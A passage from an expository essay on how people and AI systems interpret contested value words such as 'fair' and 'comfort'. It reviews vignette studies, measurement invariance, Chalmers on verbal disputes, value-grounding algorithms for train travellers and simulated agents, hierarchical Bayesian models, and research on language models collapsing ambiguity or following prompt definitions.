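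Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues tested health vignettes from World Health Organization surveys of 52,388 people in ten countries, along with similar ones from a survey of 4,528 people. The results were encouraging for response consistency, but vignette equivalence failed substantially, both between countries and between socioeconomic groups. They conclude that these vignettes don't make people's health ratings comparable. They give the example of a character who sees a doctor every year. Readers in rich countries might take this as a sensible check-up and a sign of good health, while readers in poor countries might infer that something is wrong with her.

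This problem has the same form as Ana and Ben's. A person's rating depends on how healthy she thinks she is and on where she draws the line between "mild" and "moderate", and we can't work out both from her ratings alone. Vignettes provide a second kind of answer, as value comparisons do, but they help only if something in them means the same thing to everyone.

That may be easier to achieve within a country than between countries. In *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, a study of people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries, both assumptions failed between countries, but vignette equivalence held within some of them. Writing better vignettes can't fully solve the problem, because making one assumption more likely to hold can make the other less likely. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* explains that more detail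 makes people more likely to understand a character in the same way, but also makes the character less like them, so they may judge the character by a different standard from the one they apply to themselves.

### Checking a questionnaire in two groups

Researchers who compare how much different societies care about a value usually rely on questionnaires with several statements about each value. Before they compare the averages, they can test for measurement invariance, which means that the statements relate to the value in the same way in each group. A common model of person j's answer to statement i is

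y_ij = t_i + l_i f_j + e_ij

where f_j is how strongly she holds the value and e_ij is random error. The loading l_i is how much her answer rises when f_j rises by one unit, and the intercept t_i is the expected answer of someone whose f_j is zero.

Suppose a questionnaire on fairness includes "People who are short of food should get more" and "People who work more should get more". In one town, people who care more about fairness agree more strongly with both statements. In another, they agree more strongly only with the one about food. The statement about work has a high loading in the first town and a loading near zero in the other, which suggests that the towns mean different things by fairness. Researchers who averaged each town's answers could mistake this for a difference in how much the towns care about fairness.

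The tests become stricter in steps. Configural invariance requires only that the same statements go with the same value in every group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and allows researchers to compare how the value relates to other things, such as voting. Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well, and researchers can safely compare averages only if it holds. To test whether loadings or intercepts are equal, researchers fit one model that forces them to be equal across groups and another that lets them differ. If the first fits much worse, they reject invariance at that step.

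This model also has an identification problem, because doubling every loading and halving every f_j would leave the predicted answers unchanged. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale, often by setting the loading of one statement to 1 in all groups. If the groups read that statement differently, the differences will seem to lie in the other statements.

The test can also miss disagreement within groups, because it compares one group with another. If half the people in each of two towns agreed with Ana about fairness and the other half with Ben, the towns could pass every step even though each town's garden committee still disagreed. A failure is ambiguous too, because a bad translation or a local habit of agreeing with any statement can cause it. Measurement invariance is therefore most useful as a warning against comparing averages, and it can't replace asking people to compare options.

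### Doing without the disputed word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers discusses how to recognise, without statistics, a dispute that exists only because people disagree about what a word means. His best-known example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once people see that there are two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

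Chalmers tests a dispute by barring the disputed word and having the parties try to state their disagreement without it. If they can, and the disagreement they state is part of the original one and isn't itself about words, the dispute was at least partly about something real. If they can't, it was probably verbal. To decide whether the new disagreement is part of the original, he suggests asking whether settling it either way would lead reasonable people to settle the original too.

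Suppose Ana and Ben are arguing over whether plan X or plan Y is fairer. When they can't use the word "fair", they agree on how well each plan meets need, how well it rewards work and which plan to adopt, so their dispute is verbal. Ruth and Owen still disagree about who should get the crates when they can't use the word.

| | Do they agree on which plan is fairer? | What do they still disagree about without the word? |
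|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | No | Nothing |
| Ruth and Joan | Yes | Whether feeding hungry members justifies asking about income |
| Ruth and Owen | No | Whether the crates should go by need or by work |

Both columns are needed. The first shows whether two people mean different things by a word, and the second shows whether they would still want different things if they agreed on its meaning. Ruth and Owen differ in both respects, so Chalmers would call their dispute partly verbal, and teaching each of them the other's definition wouldn't end it.

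Agreement can also be merely verbal, when people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. On Ruth and Owen's committee, "We should share the crates fairly" is one such sentence. A system that looked only for disputes would miss this kind of agreement.

Chalmers calls his variant for disputes over definitions the subscript gambit. Ana and Ben would replace "fair" with "fair₁", for equal consideration of need and work, and "fair₂", for need alone, and then see whether they still disagree about anything. They might still disagree about which of the two the garden's rules require. Chalmers accepts that a verbal dispute can matter when a law, contract or promise depends on the word. Plunkett and Sundell have the same situation in mind when they describe people negotiating over how to use a word.

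The test can fail, particularly for value words. If a language had only one moral term, "good", barring it could leave two people unable to state a real moral disagreement, and the test would wrongly call their dispute verbal. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in a language like English and arise only for especially primitive concepts. Ruth and Owen can do without "fair" because they still have "should". If "should", "deserve" and "ought" were also barred, they might be unable to state their disagreement, though they would still vote for different plans. Their votes are useful evidence because people can disagree about what to do without having the words for it.

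Chalmers offers the test as a heuristic rather than a mechanical procedure, because somebody has to judge whether the remaining disagreement is itself verbal. The test also works only when two people know they disagree, and people often don't realize that they do.

### Asking each person separately

A technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging it, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old codebase written in Lua, but the engineer spends the week studying PyTorch, a modern tool with a similar name. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce conversations in which people seem to agree but have understood different things. The paper uses "alignment" to mean agreement between the people in a conversation, not the alignment of AI systems with human values.

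People would have mentioned such a disagreement if they knew about it, so asking them whether they disagree won't reveal it. Liu and colleagues instead have a language model read the transcript, along with each participant's role and expertise, and write a few multiple-choice questions about what the group decided. The participants answer separately. If two of them pick different options, their answers are evidence of a disagreement, so the model doesn't have to judge whether there is one.

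They tested the method on 18 real work meetings with 43 participants. Three models wrote questions for each meeting, and the participants answered them without knowing which model had written each one. When their answers differed, they marked whether the question had exposed a genuine disagreement that nobody had voiced. The best model, a small one trained for this task, found an average of 2.89 such disagreements per meeting, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4 and 1.67 for the small model before training. Together the three found 87 distinct disagreements, or nearly five per meeting, and the trained model found only about half of them.

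These figures show that unvoiced disagreements are common in meetings, but not how many would have caused trouble. Some may concern points that nobody had thought about until they had to choose among four options. The participants' own judgments are a reasonable safeguard against trivial questions, though people who have just seen that their answers differ may be inclined to think the difference matters.

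To compare models more systematically, Liu and colleagues generated conversations with planted disagreements and kept 300 of them for testing. Each model wrote questions, which another model answered as the participants. The models were scored by F1, which combines the share of a model's questions that exposed a planted disagreement with the share of planted disagreements it found. The best of the nine models that had not been trained for this task, GPT-5.4, scored 49.5%. The trained model scored 51.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, though its advantage was clearer in the real meetings.

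Asking questions worked much better than having a model look for disagreements in the transcript. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to list the hidden disagreements, it scored 32.2%. Its score rose to 82.0% when it could also read the participants' private goals and unstated assumptions, which suggests that the main obstacle is missing information rather than poor reasoning. A system that reads only what Ruth and Owen write to each other would lack the same kind of information.

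The study was about work meetings, not value words. Only 24.2% of the planted disagreements were about the definition of a shared term, and the rest were about things like criteria, scope and procedure. It is unclear whether the method would work as well for "fair" as for "Torch". The engineer can immediately say which Torch he meant, but Owen may work out part of what he means by fairness while he answers.

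The method should still roughly transfer if the question writer chooses the options well. A useful question presents two plans that people would rank differently for fairness depending on which of the suspected meanings they use, as Ana and Ben do with X and Y. Asking whether fairness matters would get the same answer from everyone on the committee. Given the two plans, each person would say, without hearing the others, how well each plan meets need and rewards work, which plan is fairer and which one to adopt. Ana and Ben would agree about the facts and the decision but discover that they disagree about which plan is fairer.

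## Learning the values of a society

A railway can't ask every passenger what fairness means to them, the way a committee can ask its members. It could fit one set of value weights to all passengers, at the risk of describing nobody well, or a separate set to each, which would take far more data. Between these options, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) describe a society by one shared grounding and a few value systems, one for each group of people. The value inference framework of Liscio and colleagues instead ends by merging everyone's ranking into one.

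The model lets people differ about how important a value is, but not about what it means. The researchers defend this by appealing to socialisation, the sociological idea that people grow up among values their society already has and then decide which ones to endorse. In their paper on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that a shared grounding also makes different people's value systems easier to compare. If Lena and Sam meant different things by comfort, her weight of 0.2 and his of 0.1 wouldn't show that she cares twice as much as he does about the same thing.

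### Coherence, representativeness and conciseness

Coherence measures how well a proposed grounding fits what people say about each value. For a single value and N people, it is

coherence = (1/N) Σ_j (share of person j's value comparisons that the alignment function reproduces)

The function reproduces a person's answer if it ranks the same option first, or gives a tie where she does. The formula averages over people, so someone who answered ten questions counts as much as someone who answered a hundred. The coherence of a whole grounding is the average coherence of its values.

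Representativeness applies the same formula to overall comparisons. It is the share of each person's overall comparisons that her group's value system reproduces, averaged over everyone.

Conciseness measures how different the groups are. The value systems of any two groups lead to different choices in some share of the comparisons, and conciseness is the smallest such share across all pairs of groups. A conciseness of 0 means that two of the value systems lead to the same choice in every comparison, so one of them is redundant.

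More groups usually mean higher representativeness and lower conciseness. To balance the two, the researchers adapt the Dunn index, a standard measure of how well a clustering separates its groups:

score = conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

Suppose two groups reproduce 90% of a town's overall comparisons, and their value systems disagree with each other on 40% of the comparisons. The score is 0.4/0.1 = 4. Adding a third group that disagrees with one of the others on only 10% of comparisons might raise representativeness to 92%, but the score would drop to 0.1/0.08 = 1.25.

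The score is undefined for a society with one group, because measuring conciseness requires two value systems to compare, so it can't be used to determine whether a society needs groups at all. The score also doesn't measure coherence. The researchers treat coherence as a precondition and compare scores only among groundings with the highest coherence the algorithm can achieve.

### How the algorithm forms groups

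The algorithm starts with random alignment functions and weights, then alternates between two steps, using a standard procedure called expectation-maximisation. First, it assigns each person to the group whose value system best reproduces her overall comparisons. Then it keeps the groups fixed and adjusts the alignment functions and the groups' weights to fit the answers better. After the adjustment, some people fit another group better, so it assigns everyone again.

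The adjustment step minimises a sum of losses:

total loss = loss on overall comparisons + λ₁ × loss on value 1 + … + λ_m × loss on value m

The loss on overall comparisons includes a bonus for keeping the two most similar groups apart. The multipliers λ give the groundings priority. Whenever a value's coherence falls below the best level reached so far, the algorithm raises that value's λ, which gives more weight to errors on its value comparisons. While coherence stays at its best level, λ slowly shrinks.

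Learning the groundings and the weights together lets the algorithm adjust the gaps between scores to fit people's choices without changing the rankings. On the Swiss train data, a single value system reproduced 80.7% of choices when the researchers fitted both together, and 75.0% when they used the simpler method of fitting the groundings first and the weights afterwards.

Expectation-maximisation can get stuck with people in the wrong groups. If a traveller who cares about cost is placed in a group that mostly cares about time, the group's weights shift slightly towards cost, which makes him more likely to stay. The algorithm therefore keeps several candidate solutions in memory and sometimes mutates one before refining it. A mutation either breaks up a group and moves its members to other groups or forms a new group from randomly chosen people. It also adds random noise to the alignment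 functions and weights. The refined solution replaces a stored one if it scores better on coherence, number of groups, conciseness and representativeness combined.

### What 388 train travellers chose

The data come from a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train journeys. The survey described each journey by its travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between trains). Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that the values guiding the choices were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. Three value systems reproduced 84.5% of the choices, compared with 80.7% for one. The table gives averages over ten runs.

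| Group | Travellers | Weights on time, cost, comfort | Choices reproduced | On business | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |
| Everyone | 388 | | 84.5% | 9% | 8% |

Going from one value system to three gives a small improvement, about a third of a choice per traveller. Some of it may be luck, because the researchers report no test on choices kept out of the training data. Suppose all travellers had the same value system and departed from it at random on 19% of their choices. A second value system that disagreed with it on four of someone's nine choices would still fit that person better about 2% of the time. Two extra value systems would then add roughly one percentage point to representativeness, and more if the algorithm shaped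 them to fit the odd cases. That leaves most of the gain of nearly four points to be explained by real differences between travellers, but a fairer test would use six of a traveller's choices to pick her group and the other three to check it.

The purpose of each trip, which the algorithm was not given, is better evidence that the groups are real. In the time group, 23% of travellers were on business, compared with 9% overall. That is about 20 people, where a grouping unrelated to purpose would give about 8, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The link between cost and shopping is much weaker than the reported figure of 92% above average suggests, because it is based on about six shoppers in a group of 38, where three would be expected. The researchers add that the pattern was consistent over all ten runs, but every run used the same 388 people.

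Even the link with business travel doesn't show that the time group holds different values from everybody else. Someone whose employer pays the fare has a reason to ignore the price on that trip, even if she considers it on holiday. The survey recorded one trip purpose per traveller, which applies to all nine of her choices, so the data can't separate a lasting priority from the circumstances of one journey. Travellers in the cost group had lower incomes and less access to a car than average, so they may care about money no more than the others do but have less of it.

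The researchers also chose the number of groups. They tried maximums from 2 to 12, and the algorithm always used as many groups as it was allowed. Two groups scored best but reproduced only 81.5% of choices, barely more than one group did, so the researchers preferred three. The three value systems are at least clearly distinct, with a conciseness of 0.429 in the results table (the text gives 46.1%).

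Which groups appear also depends on how strictly the algorithm protects the groundings. In a three-group run where the multipliers λ stayed at their low starting value, representativeness rose to 86.4% and the groups had 166, 149 and 73 members. No group put a weight of more than 0.12 on time. The group of 88 travellers who seem to care mostly about speed therefore appears only when the algorithm holds "time" to the researchers' definition.

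### Who decided what "comfort" means

With three groups, as with one, coherence was exactly 1 in every run. This shows only that the networks learned the rule used to generate the value comparisons. It isn't evidence that Swiss travellers agree about what makes a journey quick, cheap or comfortable, because no traveller made any of the comparisons. The researchers generated them all from the journeys' attributes and applied the same rule to everybody, so agreement was guaranteed. The shorter journey always served time efficiency better, the cheaper one always served cost efficiency better, and a journey counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a lower headway.

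In 28% of cases, neither journey had both fewer changes and more frequent service. The researchers assumed no preference in these cases and let the model rank the two journeys for comfort in either order. People would be most likely to disagree about these cases. A traveller with two heavy suitcases would call the journey with fewer changes more comfortable, while one who hates waiting on cold platforms might choose the more frequent service. So the study left out the data that would have shown different meanings of comfort.

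This freedom also makes the weights hard to interpret. When the algorithm learned one value system for everyone, it put almost all the weight on comfort, and the researchers suspect that it exploited the 28%. The networks received all four attributes, so the function labelled "comfort" could rank the faster or cheaper journey higher in the open cases. Some of the 262 "comfort" travellers may therefore have chosen by price or speed.

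### Groups that act over time

The 2026 successor by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues handles sequences of decisions. It also learns a policy for each group, which is a rule for what to do in every situation given that group's priorities.

A reward function that fits a fixed set of comparisons can still produce bad behaviour, because a policy trained to maximise it may reach situations that the comparisons didn't cover and that the function scores far too highly. The new algorithm therefore keeps collecting comparisons as it learns. It first learns from a fixed dataset until coherence and representativeness both reach 0.85. It then runs its current policies, picks pairs of the resulting courses of action, and has randomly selected agents judge which one serves each value better and which one they prefer overall. It uses these judgements to revise the grounding, the weights and the groups, and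 continues training the policies.

The researchers tested this on two simulated societies. One has 15 firefighters with five value systems, who act on professionalism and proximity. The other has 28 agents with 14 value systems and concerns a car that has to reach its destination (achievement) without endangering pedestrians (safety) or driving over bumps (comfort). The researchers compared the new method with the 2025 one and with PbMORL, an existing method that learns several reward functions from comparisons. PbMORL doesn't sort people into groups, so they assigned each agent to the best-fitting of a set of evenly spaced weights. All figures come from comparisons that the researchers held back for testing.

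| | 2025 method | PbMORL | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firefighters** | | | |
| Representativeness | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.968 |
| Coherence, professionalism | 0.860 | 0.863 | 0.967 |
| Coherence, proximity | 0.858 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| **Car** | | | |
| Representativeness | 0.771 | 0.890 | 0.908 |
| Coherence, achievement | 0.775 | 0.884 | 0.886 |
| Coherence, safety | 0.682 | 0.750 | 0.883 |
| Coherence, comfort | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.748 |

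The new method did best on every line, but the comparison with the 2025 method isn't quite fair because that method learned only from the fixed dataset. PbMORL is a better comparison because it also made queries while learning. Compared with PbMORL, the new method had its clearest advantage in coherence, which it is explicitly designed to maximise.

On the firefighters' comparisons, the 2025 method reproduced more than nine preferences out of ten, but the policies trained on its reward functions were useless. Their maximum utility loss, which is how far the learned policies fall short of the best available behaviour in the worst case, was 46.7 for the 2025 method's groups, compared with 1.2 for PbMORL's and 0.2 for the new method's. A representativeness of 0.9 may be quite good for a system that only predicts choices between train journeys, but a system that acts on what it has learned seems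 to need a closer fit, or else feedback on its own behaviour.

The new method found four groups of firefighters in eight runs out of ten and all five in the other two. For the car, it found between four and six groups, although the agents had 14 value systems. Conciseness was below 0.05 in both societies, so the two most similar groups disagreed on fewer than one comparison in twenty. The researchers suspect that quite different weights often lead to the same preferences here. If so, merging the groups loses little. They also found some pairs of groups with different preferences but the same policy.

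The improvement took millions of answers. According to the settings listed in the supplement, the firefighter algorithm asked each of 11 agents about 300 pairs every 500 steps for 200,000 steps. That comes to about 1.3 million judgements of pairs, each with three answers. Simulated agents can answer that many questions, but no group of real firefighters could. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real use would require fewer questions.

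### Testing whether a meaning is shared

Both papers assume that people nearly agree on what the value words mean, so a grounding with a coherence close to 1 should exist. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that this assumption may fail, for example in multicultural societies. A low coherence could warn of such a failure, but it is less informative than it seems.

Suppose everyone in a society judges the same pairs, and on a share d of those pairs half the people favour one option and half the other. Whichever option a grounding puts first, it reproduces the answers of only half the people on each disputed pair. If it declares a tie, it reproduces nobody's. Even if it gets all the other pairs right, then,

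coherence ≤ (1 − d) × 1 + d × 1/2 = 1 − d/2

A coherence of 0.85 could therefore come from a society that splits evenly on 30% of pairs, or from one that agrees on every pair but whose grounding the algorithm has learned wrongly for 15% of them. If real travellers had made the comfort comparisons and split evenly on the 28% of cases that the researchers left open, no grounding could have scored higher than 0.86.

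The simulations show how large the learning error can be. All the agents in the car study shared the same grounding, so a coherence of 1 was possible, but the best method reached only 0.748 on comfort. Someone who saw that figure in a study of real people might conclude that those people disagreed on half of all pairs.

A small minority lowers coherence even less. If a share q of people dissents on a share d of pairs, the limit is 1 − qd. Ruth and Joan rank division by need above division by hours, and both above alphabetical order. Suppose Owen puts hours first, need second and alphabetical order last. He disagrees with the others about one pair out of three, so a grounding that copies Ruth's order has a coherence of (1 + 1 + 2/3)/3, or about 0.89. This is a good result by the standards of the table above, even though the committee can't agree on who gets the crates. The algorithm would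 then have to attribute Owen's votes to his weights and would put him in the same group as Joan, and representativeness could still be perfect.

A high coherence can also be misleading if no two people judge the same pair. According to the supplement to the 2025 paper, this was the case in the Swiss survey, where each traveller saw different journeys. If one traveller had judged comfort by the number of changes and another by headway, a flexible network might have fitted a single function to both sets of nine answers. The limit of 1 − d/2 would apply again only when the function had to predict new answers.

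A designer can separate disagreement from learning error by giving everyone some of the same pairs and comparing people's answers with each other before comparing them with a network's. In the society that splits evenly on 30% of pairs, two people picked at random will give the same answer about 85% of the time. In the society that agrees completely, they will differ only through slips, and asking the same person a few questions twice shows how common slips are. The designer can also check each person's coherence. Learning error tends to lower everyone's coherence by a similar amount, so Owen's 0.67 beside two perfect scores suggests that he means something else by the word.

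### Letting people vary around a group

The model of a society assumes that everybody has exactly the same grounding and that everybody in a group has exactly the same weights, which is rarely true of real people. Hierarchical Bayesian models relax these assumptions. They describe each person by her own numbers, assume that those numbers vary around a typical value for her group, and learn the typical value together with each person's numbers.

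Suppose travellers in some group put an average weight of 0.6 on comfort, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A new member's first few choices suggest a weight of 0.2, but with so few choices the standard error is 0.2. If both distributions are bell curves, the best estimate weights each number by one over its variance:

(25 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.6) / (25 + 100) = 0.52

For now the model treats her mostly as a typical member. Once she has made enough choices to cut the standard error to 0.05, her own figure gets a weight of 400 instead of 25, and the estimate falls to 0.28. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It lets a system make a sensible guess about someone it has little data on and revise it as more data comes in.

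Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, use such a model to explain how children might learn to weigh the interests of different people. They represent a person's moral outlook as weights on six principles, which are to care about oneself, one's relatives, one's own group, everyone, people with whom one has a mutual relationship, and members of a wider cooperative community. How much one person cares about another is the sum of the weights on the principles that apply to the two of them, plus a term for any personal feelings, so a woman who puts a high weight on relatives will care about a cousin she has never met.

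The weights W_i of each person come from a distribution around the norm of her group g:

W_i ~ Normal(W_norm^g, Σ^g)

where Σ^g describes how much members of the group differ. The model then rescales the weights so that they are positive and add up to 1. The learner knows neither the norm nor anyone's individual weights, and has to infer both from what people do.

The researchers simulated a society of 20 agents in two groups, and a learner that mostly saw the behaviour of its own relatives and group. They show its beliefs after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 decisions. It quickly learned the weights of its relatives and its own group but remained very uncertain about the other group. This uncertainty is reasonable, since a learner that applied its own group's norm to strangers would be confident and possibly wrong. But the learner's model had the same form as the society it was learning about, as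 in the simulations by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, so the result doesn't show that people learn this way. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built on the theory to have autonomous vehicles learn from human moral judgements.

In this model, people differ almost entirely in how much each kind of relationship matters to them. Everyone agrees on who counts as a relative, and the learner can observe this. Mutual relationships are a partial exception, because the learner has to infer from behaviour which pairs of people have one while also inferring how much such relationships matter to them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that the model learned these relationships more slowly and with more mistakes.

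### Word meanings that differ from person to person

The same mathematics applies to word meanings. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) models how people learn what words mean to a particular partner and to their community as a whole. In its example, a doctor tells a patient that he has a "sclerotic aorta". The phrase is precise to her colleagues, but she should allow for the chance that it means little to him. She can be much more confident that he understands "dog".

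In the model, φ_k stands for what words mean to partner k, Θ for what they tend to mean in the community, and D_k for everything observed in conversation with that partner. After each exchange, the listener updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(φ_k, Θ | D_k) ∝ P(D_k | φ_k) × P(φ_k | Θ) × P(Θ)

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible set of meanings explains what the partner said and did. The second makes unusual meanings less likely until there is evidence for them, and the third contains prior beliefs about the community. Evidence from one partner changes beliefs about the community, but only slowly, because that partner may not be typical of it.

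Hawkins and colleagues developed the model to explain experiments in which one person repeatedly describes abstract figures so that another can pick them out. Speakers start with long descriptions such as "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand", and within a few rounds need only "martini". In one experiment, speakers went back to longer descriptions when the researchers replaced the listener after six rounds. In another, which had only four groups of eight, each person played a drawing version with every other member of their group in turn. They started over with each new partner at first, but after several partners they began to reuse drawings that had worked before. Both results fit a learner who treats a meaning as private to one partner until several partners share it.

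The community level also includes how much people differ in what they mean by each word, which is what a value-learning system most needs to know. After talking to thirty gardeners, a system might find that nearly all rank the plans in the same order for privacy but differ a good deal over fairness. When a new member joined, it could then assume she meant the usual thing by "privacy" and ask her what she meant by "fair". Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have to assume consensus on every value, but this system would estimate how much consensus there is on each one.

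Applying the model to value words raises a problem with feedback. After each round of the game, both players learn which figure the speaker meant and which one the listener chose. Hawkins and colleagues say that without such feedback, people can only rely on their prior expectations. When Ruth asks the software to share the crates fairly, the software gets no feedback on which division she had in mind unless she complains about the result. A value comparison would supply this feedback. The model would also need richer meanings, because a grounding has to rank options, while in most of the simulations a word either applies to an object or doesn't.

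A full model of a society could give each person her own grounding, which varies around the community's, and her own weights, which vary around her group's, but it would still need both kinds of question. Ana and Ben make the same choices with different meanings of fairness, so their choices alone can't distinguish the two meanings. With choices alone, the model would report whichever combination of meaning and weights was more common according to its prior, possibly with unjustified confidence if the designer had assumed that meanings hardly vary.

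A bell curve suits a community whose members differ slightly, for example about how much a delay detracts from comfort, but not one divided into distinct groups. If half a community agreed with Ruth and half with Owen, the curve would centre on a grounding that counts need and hours equally. The model would start from that grounding for every new member, even though nobody holds it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding a layer between the person and the community, so that a learner can infer which sub-community a partner belongs to. A new gardener's first answer about fairness would then place her near Ruth or near Owen.

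The sub-communities would have to be inferred from people's answers, whereas Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tell their learner which group each person belongs to. A designer could sort people by nationality or age instead, but Hanel and colleagues found that people from the same country often illustrate the same value differently. Partial pooling by country could therefore draw on evidence from people who mean something else by the word.

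## Value words in language models

Suppose the garden committee gives a chatbot its membership list and asks it to share the ten crates fairly. The chatbot's language model has never seen Ruth's or Owen's comparisons, but it will still produce a list of names based on some interpretation of "fairly". The chatbots that interviewed people about respect and honesty let them explain what they meant, but most uses of a language model don't include that step.

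Models also make choices, such as which considerations to raise in an answer, and researchers have begun to infer values from those choices much as they would from a person's. A model may use a value word differently from the people around it, whether it is interpreting them or showing values of its own.

### One reading out of several

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model applies a single interpretation to a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the deliberation and argument through which people usually work out what the term should mean. The definition covers words with distinct senses, such as "harmful", which can mean physically, emotionally or reputationally harmful, and words with no sharp boundary, such as "tall". It excludes cases where the context makes one sense clearly right.

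One example is an Iowa school district that had to comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts". In 2023, it used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book. The Bible is a borderline case under such a law, and a plain "yes" or "no" hides what makes it borderline. In another example, a hiring manager asks a model which applicant is most qualified. "Qualified" could refer to productivity, leadership or getting on with the team. The model may name a candidate based on one of these, and the manager may mistake the answer for an objective assessment.

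Courts and officials also settle what open-ended words mean, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are different because so many people put their questions to the same few systems and tend to treat a polished answer as final. An official decision also usually has an identifiable author and some way to contest it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sort the possible harms into those that affect how people reason, what the answer contains, and how a whole community uses the word.

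| Level | Risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Deliberative closure | People stop working out for themselves what the word should mean |
| Process | Pedagogical erosion | Learners get less practice with open questions |
| Process | Displacement of interpretive authority | The power to settle meanings moves from accountable people to model developers |
| Output | Epistemic narrowing | Users don't see the other readings, or that a case is borderline |
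| Output | Normative smuggling | The model's criteria replace the user's and look neutral |
| Ecosystem | Interpretive lock-in | Later users and datasets inherit an early reading |
| Ecosystem | Monoculture | Different models all settle the word the same way |
| Ecosystem | Breakdown of shared meaning | Users get different readings of one word, or a fixed reading splits a group that an open word held together |
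| Ecosystem | Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | People lose the habit of living with open questions |

If the chatbot divides the crates by need, Owen sees a list presented as fair, with no sign that anyone chose between two meanings of the word. This is normative smuggling. The chatbot could avoid it by saying which meaning it used, but that could cause another of the harms in the table. Ruth and Owen both accept "We should share the crates fairly", and the committee may have stayed united because nobody said what "fairly" meant. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would count the resulting split as a loss, but a designer who wants to learn what the members mean needs to know about the disagreement.

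The taxonomy is a conceptual argument, with examples mostly from other people's studies and news reports. It includes the caveats that models often have to choose one reading to be useful and that not every harm arises every time. It doesn't measure how often a model's default reading differs from the user's.

### When the prompt contains a definition

A user can avoid the default reading by writing a definition into the prompt, provided the model follows it. Social scientists already rely on models to do this when they have them label thousands of texts according to a written definition of, say, terrorism, and report the labels as following that definition. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the definition affects the labels.

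The researchers collected 25 competing definitions of six concepts from published datasets and studies. Three models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5) labelled the same texts under each definition of a concept as "include", "exclude" or, if the text lacked a fact the definition requires, "indeterminate". Definition sensitivity is the share of texts that get different labels under two competing definitions, averaged over all pairs of definitions. Since new wording alone can change a model's answers, the researchers also paraphrased some definitions without changing their rules. The paraphrase floor is the share of labels that differ between these wordings. The table gives the range across the three models.

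| Concept | Labels that differ between definitions | Labels that differ between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1% | 5.6–12.0% |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7% | 11.7–15.2% |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1% | 10.9–13.9% |
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0% | 1.4–2.2% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4% | 7.6–11.8% |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0% | 4.9–22.2% |

For every concept and every model, a new definition changed 1.8 to 7 times as many labels as a new wording did. The changes also made sense given the definitions. One text describes about a dozen people outside a high school who want a school board member to resign. All three models labelled it a protest under a definition that requires three participants, and excluded it under one that requires 50. When the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, revised its definition to leave out labour strikes, Gemma moved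 264 texts from "include" to "exclude" and 10 the other way.

A designer might therefore try to get Ruth's judgements from a model by giving it her definition of fairness. Her rule, "Most crates go to members who are short of food", is about as easy to check as a minimum crowd size. But the result may not carry over to "respect" or "dignity", because many value words don't come with such a rule and none of the six concepts names something people consider worth pursuing.

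The models didn't follow the definitions perfectly either. Any text that fits a definition of assassination limited to successful attacks must also fit the definition without that limit. But when the models applied the wider definition, they left out between 4.5% and 9.6% of the texts they included under the narrower one. Ordinary inconsistency could explain this, since Sonnet changed 12.2% of a sample of its assassination labels when it ran again with the same prompt. A model's prior notion of a concept can also be a better guide than a definition. Mamaev and colleagues cite work by Halterman and Keith, who found that after they had removed the other parts of the labelling instructions, removing the definition as well raised the models' scores.

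The percentages are hard to compare across concepts. The researchers chose the hate speech texts at random, and no model included more than 3.3% of them under any definition, so there were few texts on which the definitions could lead to different labels. They chose the protest texts partly for being borderline. A change from "include" to "indeterminate" also counts as much as a change to "exclude", so some of the sensitivity comes from definitions that require facts a news report leaves out.

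Sonnet's 61.0% for fake news is the most misleading figure. The texts were 600 single-sentence claims, without the publisher information that some definitions of fake news require. Sonnet received the claims in twelve batches and usually gave every claim in a batch the same label. The four definitions came from Allcott and Gentzkow, Lazer and colleagues, Gelfert, and Zhou and Zafarani.

| Definition | Sonnet's labels |
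|---|---|
| Allcott and Gentzkow | "exclude" for nearly all claims |
| Lazer and colleagues | "exclude" in eight batches, "indeterminate" in four |
| Gelfert | "indeterminate" for nearly all claims |
| Zhou and Zafarani | "indeterminate" for nearly all claims |

These labels are enough to reconstruct the result. Allcott and Gentzkow's definition differs from Gelfert's and from Zhou and Zafarani's on nearly 100% of the claims, while those two differ from each other on almost none. The definition by Lazer and colleagues differs from Allcott and Gentzkow's in four batches out of twelve, and from each of the other two in eight. The average over the six pairs is

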